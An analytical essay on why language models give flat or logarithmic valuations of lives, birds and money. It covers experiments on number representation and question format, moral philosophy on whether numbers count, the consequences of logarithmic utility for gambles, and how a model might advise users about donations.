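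None of these studies appears to test valuation, and the link between a logarithmic representation and a model's answers is weak even for simple comparisons. Mistral had a logarithmic representation, but when asked which of two numbers written in digits was larger, it was right only half the time because it chose by position. Llama was right 99.9 per cent of the time. Cacioli also shifted Llama's activations along the direction that tracks a number's size. At an early layer, this changed the probability of its answers by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times the effect of a shift in a random direction. At a later layer, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the effect was hardly larger than that of a random shift.

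Llama almost never confused numbers written in digits. If larger models are at least as accurate, misreading is unlikely to explain much of the logarithmic curves from forced choices between lives when the outcomes use digits. Llama did confuse numbers in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", and did so more often when their ratio was small. Its accuracy on these rose from 75 per cent when the larger number was 5 per cent bigger to 89 per cent when it was three times as big.

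The clearest evidence against a pure failure to represent quantity comes from Marks and Vollberg's lists. Exponents were about 0.2 when sums were rated in isolation, but rose almost to 1 when the sums were listed together. If a model hadn't registered the difference between £1 and £10, seeing them side by side would not help. GPT-5 nano's ratings are weak evidence because it mostly copied the sums, which requires no sense of their size. Kimi K2.5's ratings are better evidence because it used its own scale, and in the share-price version a straight line described them best in 28 of 30 runs.

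The lists show that compression doesn't force the ratings to be flat. They don't rule out compression itself, because a model could still store numbers logarithmically and convert them back when a task requires it.

### The form of the question

If the form of the question causes the flatness, the same model should become more sensitive to quantity when only the form changes. The form could flatten answers by limiting them, by prompting a stock answer whatever the amount, or by presenting a single quantity with nothing to compare it to.

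A limit clearly matters in some experiments, such as the one that capped donations at $5, but it can't explain every flat result. In the water-quality survey, most of the newest models' valuations were well below the highest tax on offer, yet they hardly grew with the area. Marks and Vollberg name two checks that they have not run. One would remove the limits of the rating scale, and the other would keep them but define the outcome that each end stands for. If the exponents stayed low in both, the scale would be a much less likely cause.

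Some models seem to have stock answers, such as the $5 that Gemini 2.5 Flash always gave in Raiyan's first experiment. GPT-4o mini's exponent for losses was the lowest that the fitting program allowed. But stock answers don't fully explain the flatness, because a model could have learned them from either human text or later training.

The best-supported explanation is that the models lack a comparison when they rate an amount on its own. Marks and Vollberg relate their results to the psychologist Christopher Hsee's work on evaluability, the idea that some features are hard to judge alone and easy to judge side by side. The list format can't fully explain the higher exponents it produced, because exponents also rose when the models rated one amount at a time with their earlier ratings in view. The prompts were longer in that condition, but there is no obvious reason why length alone would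 raise the exponents.

The scale's limit and the lack of comparison may also interact. In 38 of the 120 runs where the model could see its earlier ratings, the best-fitting curve rose almost in a straight line and then levelled off. Marks and Vollberg suggest that the ends of the scale were constraining these ratings. A model that gives a small sum a high rating soon reaches the top of the scale and can't rate larger sums any higher.

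This evidence is more direct than that for the other three explanations, because the researchers changed the question and kept the model the same. But it covers only two models, small amounts of money and small changes in share prices. It also doesn't explain why an isolated question gets a flat answer rather than an erratic one. When the prompt offers nothing to compare a quantity with, the model may rely on what it learned from human text.

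### An experiment to separate the four

One experiment could separate the explanations if it used a model whose developer had released a copy from each stage of training. Each copy would complete the same unfinished sentence by stating how much a programme to save a given number of birds is worth, with no upper limit on the value. The number of birds would range from 10 to 10 million, with a separate prompt for each number.

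The researchers would repeat this with an invented machine part that a factory buys in bulk. People write about bulk purchases as if the total price rises roughly with the quantity, but the model would not know this part's price. Half of the prompts would also give a reference value, such as $100 for 1,000 birds or 1,000 parts.

| Main cause | Base version | Tuned versions | Are parts as flat as birds? | Does a reference value make birds proportional? |
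|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | Flat | Flat | No | Only partly |
| Later training | Steeper | Flat | Possibly | Only partly |
| Representation of numbers | Flat | Flat | Yes | No |
| Form of the question | Flat | Flat | Yes | Yes |

Repeating some of the prompts with a rating from 0 to 50 would show how much a limited scale adds to the flatness. The researchers could also test the representation directly by leaving "2,000 birds" in the prompt but replacing the activations for 2,000 with those for 200,000. If the stated value changed as much as it does when the prompt contains 200,000, the model would be using that representation to set the value. No one appears to have run either test.

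## Is a flat or logarithmic valuation a mistake?

The cause of a model's flat valuations doesn't settle whether they are wrong. The case against flat valuations of lives is that a person who drowns loses as much whether she is the only victim or one of a thousand. If each rescue adds the same value v, however many others there are, then saving N people is worth v·N. Paul Slovic presents this linear relationship in *If I look at the mass I will never act* as one model of how we should value lives. He thinks people who reason deliberately would probably accept its premise, that every life has equal value.

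If the value of saving N people is logarithmic, U(N) = ln(N), the second person saved adds 0.69 and the 1,001st adds 0.001, so the second counts almost 700 times as much. But which person is second and which is 1,001st depends only on the order in which someone happens to count them.

Valuing people equally does not by itself rule out a flat or logarithmic valuation. Someone could give all 1,000 people the same weight and still hold that this weight falls as the group grows. The argument for proportionality also needs the premise that one person's weight doesn't depend on how many others are rescued, and most defenders of flatter curves reject that premise.

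Slovic offers a second model, in which large losses are disproportionately serious because they threaten a whole community. In this model, the value of saving lives rises faster than their number if everyone at risk is saved, but it can rise more slowly if only some are. Suppose 1,000 people are in danger and the harm grows with the square of the number of deaths. Saving the first 500 removes three quarters of the harm, and saving the rest removes one quarter. A curve that levels off could therefore be reasonable for a single threatened community, though not for strangers scattered across the world.

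### Budgets, kayaks and good causes

Limited budgets, which economists point to, explain less of the flatness than they seem to. Suppose a household has $30,000 a year, values money logarithmically and values birds in exact proportion to their number. If it would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds, it would pay about $7,000 to save 200,000. That is only an eighth less than the $8,000 it would pay if its budget had no effect. The shoppers in the bird study offered $88 to save 200,000 birds.

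A household that sets aside $100 a year for charity would reach its limit much sooner. Its payments would then reflect the size of its charity budget rather than how much it values birds. It would still have a reason to choose the larger programme if both cost the same.

A limited budget can keep payments from rising much as the number saved grows, but it can't make someone indifferent between a small and a large rescue at the same price. It also can't explain the logarithmic curve for lives, because the forced choices behind that curve involve no payment.

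Another defence is that each additional unit of most goods is worth less than the last. A second kayak is worth less to the same owner, who can paddle only one at a time, and an extra $1,000 matters less to someone who is already rich. Dickert, Vastfjall and colleagues note in *Scope insensitivity* that applying this pattern to lifesaving implies less concern for each individual as the number of people grows.

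A second kayak adds less value than the first because the same owner gets both, whereas each rescue mainly benefits a different person. A thousand kayaks would also be worth about a thousand times as much as one if they went to a thousand people who each wanted one.

A flat or logarithmic valuation of animals can be reasonable, depending on why someone values them. A birdwatcher may hardly care whether a marsh has 20,000 ducks or 200,000, and a conservationist may care mainly that the species survives. Neither reason applies to someone who wants to keep each bird from dying slowly in oil.

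A valuation may also express support for a cause rather than a price for a number of units, as Kahneman and colleagues argue about survey answers. If a respondent offers $25 to mean "I am in favour of protecting birds", it is not a mistake to offer the same amount for any number of birds. It would be a mistake, though, to divide the $25 by the number of birds to get a price per bird.

This defence works less well for advice. When Claude Sonnet 5 advised a family on how to vote on a clean-up tax, the question was whether the clean-up was worth the money, which an expression of support for clean water doesn't answer.

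### Should the numbers count?

Some philosophers deny that five deaths are worse than one. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines having a limited supply of a drug that six strangers need to survive. One of them needs all of it, and the other five need a fifth each. Taurek would flip a coin, so that each of the six has an even chance of surviving. He would do the same if it were one person against fifty.

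Taurek thinks David could fairly ask "Worse for whom?" if someone told him that five deaths are worse than his. Each death is terrible for the person who dies, but nobody suffers a loss five times as great. Taurek would save five equally valuable objects from a fire rather than one, because together they are worth five times as much to him. But he thinks that adding up people's losses treats people like objects.

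Parfit (1978) replies in *Innumerate Ethics* that adding up suffering across people makes as much sense as adding it up within one life. A person can judge that fifty minor headaches would be worse for her than one migraine, although she would never feel all fifty at once. If a sum of suffering can matter without being felt at one time, it is unclear why one person must feel it all for it to matter.

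Taurek also argues that if David owned the drug, he could take it himself without doing wrong, so a stranger who owns it can't have a duty to give it to the five. Parfit answers that David is permitted to favour himself, but that this permission doesn't extend to a stranger who loses nothing either way. Parfit also denies that only tossing a coin shows equal concern. He writes, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more," so a rescuer who gives every survival the same weight will save the larger group.

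Another reply is meant to avoid adding claims together. Kamm (2005), in *Aggregation and two moral methods*, discusses the argument that one person on each side balances the other, so any further person breaks the tie. If the rescuer still flipped a coin, that further person's presence would have made no difference. Michael Otsuka objects that the extra person tips the balance only in combination with someone else, so the argument still adds claims together. As Otsuka describes the principle at stake, a rescuer should consider each individual's claim separately and never add them up.

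Parfit's reply seems stronger because he directly defends adding up losses. But neither reply shows that value should rise in proportion to the number of people. The balancing argument shows at most that five people should come before one, which is also true on a logarithmic curve. Parfit's argument supports adding equal losses, but this gives proportionality only if each loss keeps its full weight as the total grows.

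Taurek's view is no better a defence of what models do. In forced choices, models almost always prefer to save more people, whereas Taurek would flip a coin. His argument also concerns conflicts between separate groups. If a programme that saves 200,000 birds includes the 2,000 that a smaller programme would save, choosing the larger programme sacrifices none of those 2,000.

Some positions fall between Taurek's and Parfit's. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* defends the view that numbers count, but that a coin toss may still be right when the choice is between saving 1,000,000 people and saving 1,000,001, because fairness could outweigh one extra life. *How the numbers count*, a handout on these cases, also lists the view that rescuers should hold a lottery. In Jens Timmermann's version, the rescuer draws one person's name at random and saves that person's group, so a group of fifty has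 a 50 in 51 chance of being saved over a single person.

A language model that chose between groups by a fair lottery among individuals would produce a logarithmic curve. It would choose a group of N over a group of M with probability N/(N + M), and a logistic choice model, a close relative of the Thurstonian model, fits these probabilities exactly with U(N) = ln(N). The curve would then reflect the lottery, not a belief that the thousandth life matters less. Nobody has shown that language models choose this way, but the example is another reason not to infer diminishing concern from the curve alone.

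### What a logarithmic curve implies for gambles

The shape of the curve matters most when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a planner values saving N lives at U(N) = ln(N) and maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average utility of the possible outcomes. Saving 1,000 people for certain has a utility of ln(1,000), or about 6.9. An even chance of saving 1,000,000 people or one person has the same expected utility, because half of ln(1,000,000) is also about 6.9 and ln(1) is 0. The planner would therefore rather save 1,001 people for certain than take the gamble, which saves about 500,000 people on average.

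Multiplying the logarithm by a slope and adding a constant, as in U(N) = a·ln(N) + b, doesn't change this result. The table shows how many people a planner with a different curve would have to save for certain to match the same gamble.

| Curve | Certain rescue worth the same as the gamble |
|---|---|
| Proportional | about 500,000 people |
| Power, ρ = 0.5 | about 250,000 |
| Power, ρ = 0.1 | about 9,200 |
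| Logarithmic | 1,000 |

The logarithmic curve and a power curve with a very low exponent can look almost alike in choices between certain outcomes, but here they differ ninefold. The logarithm also falls without limit as N approaches zero. A planner who followed it strictly would choose saving one person for certain over a gamble that saves a million people but has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving nobody. Replacing ln(N) with ln(N + 1) removes this problem but hardly changes the original example. An even chance of saving 1,000,000 people or nobody is then worth the same as saving 999 people for certain.

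The total can also depend on how a planner groups people. Saving 1,000 people in one town has a value of 6.9. If the planner counts them as ten villages of 100 and adds the villages' values, the total is 46, which is more than the 13.8 for saving a city of a million. If the planner counts them as 1,000 separate individuals, the total is zero. A different constant b would change these totals, but no constant makes all three agree, because only a proportional curve gives the same total for every grouping.

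The planner could avoid this by counting everyone before taking the logarithm, but then someone has to decide whose rescues to count. Suppose other people's efforts will save ten million lives this year and the planner applies the logarithm to the worldwide total. Saving another million then adds about 950 times as much value as saving another thousand, close to the 1,000 times that a proportional valuation would give. The extreme results come from applying the logarithm only to the lives that the planner saves.

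Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) examine this kind of preference in *On the desire to make a difference*. They argue that risk aversion about the difference one makes oneself conflicts with benevolence, the wish for the world to go better, but they do not call it immoral.

One problem with a logarithmic valuation is that it can favour a clearly worse plan. Suppose another team has an even chance of saving 100 people or nobody. Plan A saves 50 more people either way, so the total is 50 or 150. Plan B saves 151 people if the other team fails and one if it succeeds, so the total is 151 or 101. The two totals are equally likely under each plan, and plan B has both the better worst case (101 against 50) and the better best case (151 against 150). But a planner who takes the logarithm of only their own rescues chooses plan A, because they value it at 50 certain rescues and plan B at about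 12 (the square root of 151 × 1).

Groups of such planners can also defeat their own aims. Imagine 1,000 aid agencies that each choose between saving 1,001 people for certain and taking their own separate gamble on saving 1,000,000 or one. If they value lives logarithmically, every agency takes the certain option, and together they save about one million people. If they had all gambled, they would almost certainly have saved more than 400 million.

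*Better difference-making views* answers that such preferences can be modified to avoid these problems. One modification compares the worst outcome of acting with the worst outcome of not acting, and the best with the best, regardless of which events lead to them. In the example with the other team, plan A adds 50 to both the worst and best totals, while plan B adds 101 to the worst and 51 to the best, so the planner would choose plan B. This modification keeps some forms of risk aversion about one's own impact but requires giving up the simple rule of taking the logarithm of the number of people one saves.

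### Do models gamble by the fitted curve?

These results apply to a language model only if the curve fitted to its choices between guaranteed outcomes also describes its choices under risk. It might not, because a model whose valuations were proportional to the number rescued would rank guaranteed rescues in the same order as a model with the fitted curve.

*Conducting Cost Benefit Analysis in Expected Utility Units Using Revealed Social Preferences* (Canning, 2023) measures a utility scale directly from a person's willingness to accept gambles between two reference points. To test how a language model values lives, a researcher could use saving one person and saving 1,000,000 as the reference points. The researcher would then find the chance of the larger rescue at which the model is indifferent between the gamble and saving 1,000 people for certain. That chance is 50 per cent if the model's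 valuation is logarithmic and about 0.1 per cent if it is proportional to the number saved.

No one appears to have run this test. The closest evidence comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who had models compare lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with other outcomes to place both on one utility scale. They then checked whether each lottery's utility matched the average utility of its outcomes. The mismatch was smaller on average for models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

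They found a similar trend for events whose probabilities the model had to judge for itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was close to the average utility of the individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances. The correlation between a model's MMLU score and its error on such events was about −0.68.

If the match also held for numbers of lives, the logarithmic curve would determine how models value lotteries over lives. But Mazeika and colleagues don't describe any lotteries over numbers of lives, and the error could be small on average for other outcomes yet large for a lottery that ranges from one life to a million.

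For money, there is already a counterexample, since GPT-5 nano's flat ratings of wins did not carry over to its choices between gambles.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) inferred models' values from decisions under uncertainty. They gave four models medical cases involving heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever or infant crying. In separate prompts, each model estimated the chance that the patient had the condition and decided whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If deferring is not an option, a model that penalizes a missed illness ten times as heavily as a false alarm should diagnose whenever the chance of illness exceeds one in eleven. Yamin and colleagues worked backwards from the decisions to the penalties that best explained them.

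The inferred costs correctly predicted 61 to 82 per cent of the models' decisions, while the costs the models reported when asked about the task in general predicted only 24 to 58 per cent. Adding a probability to the prompt made the decisions more consistent, but it also changed the inferred costs, making models act as if deferring were more costly. The study didn't vary the number of patients, so it provides no evidence about the curve for lives, but it suggests that a curve measured from gambles could depend on how the prompt presents the odds.

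### What should a model advise?

Suppose a user would give $80 to save 2,000 birds and about the same to save 200,000. If they ask a model where to donate, it could copy this valuation, correct it, or show them both programmes side by side.

Copying respects the user's right to decide what to do with their own money. It also fits proposals to train models on the public's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which another model played people with profiles drawn from US census data. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73 to 91 per cent. They proposed this training as a way to reduce bias, but if citizens' valuations are flat, it would make the model's valuations flat too.

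It is hard to know which human valuations a model should copy, because the same person may offer one sum for a programme on its own and another after seeing a larger programme. Models also don't reliably adopt the trade-offs that users state. When Yamin and colleagues told models how serious each type of error was, the models' implied weights on those errors usually moved in the right direction but often fell short of the target or overshot it. For GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, the weights moved in the wrong direction in a quarter of cases.

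The case for correcting users is that many would reject their own flat valuations, so a model that points out the discrepancy holds them to their own standard. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* calls the decline in compassion for larger groups troubling, partly because it conflicts with how people believe lives should be valued and how they expect to react. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Psychic Numbing* also describes a gap between how people think they should value lives and how they do, and treats it as a bias to overcome.

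But a flat answer alone doesn't reveal that standard. The user may have a fixed charity budget, care mainly about the survival of a species, or agree with Taurek. A model that silently replaced the user's valuation with a proportional one would override these reasons without knowing whether they applied. The model's own valuations may also be no more sensitive to quantity than the user's.

Showing the numbers side by side lets users apply their own standard. If it had the evidence, the model could say that one $80 donation would save about 10 birds and another about 1,000, and ask whether the difference matters to the user. As in the human studies, users may answer partly by ranking the options, so the model's choice of programmes to list could still influence the answer. Stating the cost per bird would help, because that figure doesn't depend on what else is on the list.

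This seems the best default for most advice, though a model should be more direct when valuations contradict each other. Someone who would pay less to clean up a whole region than to clean up only the part they live in has probably made a mistake, whatever their views on adding up lives.

An AI agent that allocates aid without consulting anyone needs a rule of its own. When the people at risk are strangers who face equal harms, the most defensible starting point is to count each of them in full. This rule doesn't depend on how the agent groups people, and it avoids the outcome where many agents each choose cautiously and together save far fewer people than they could have.
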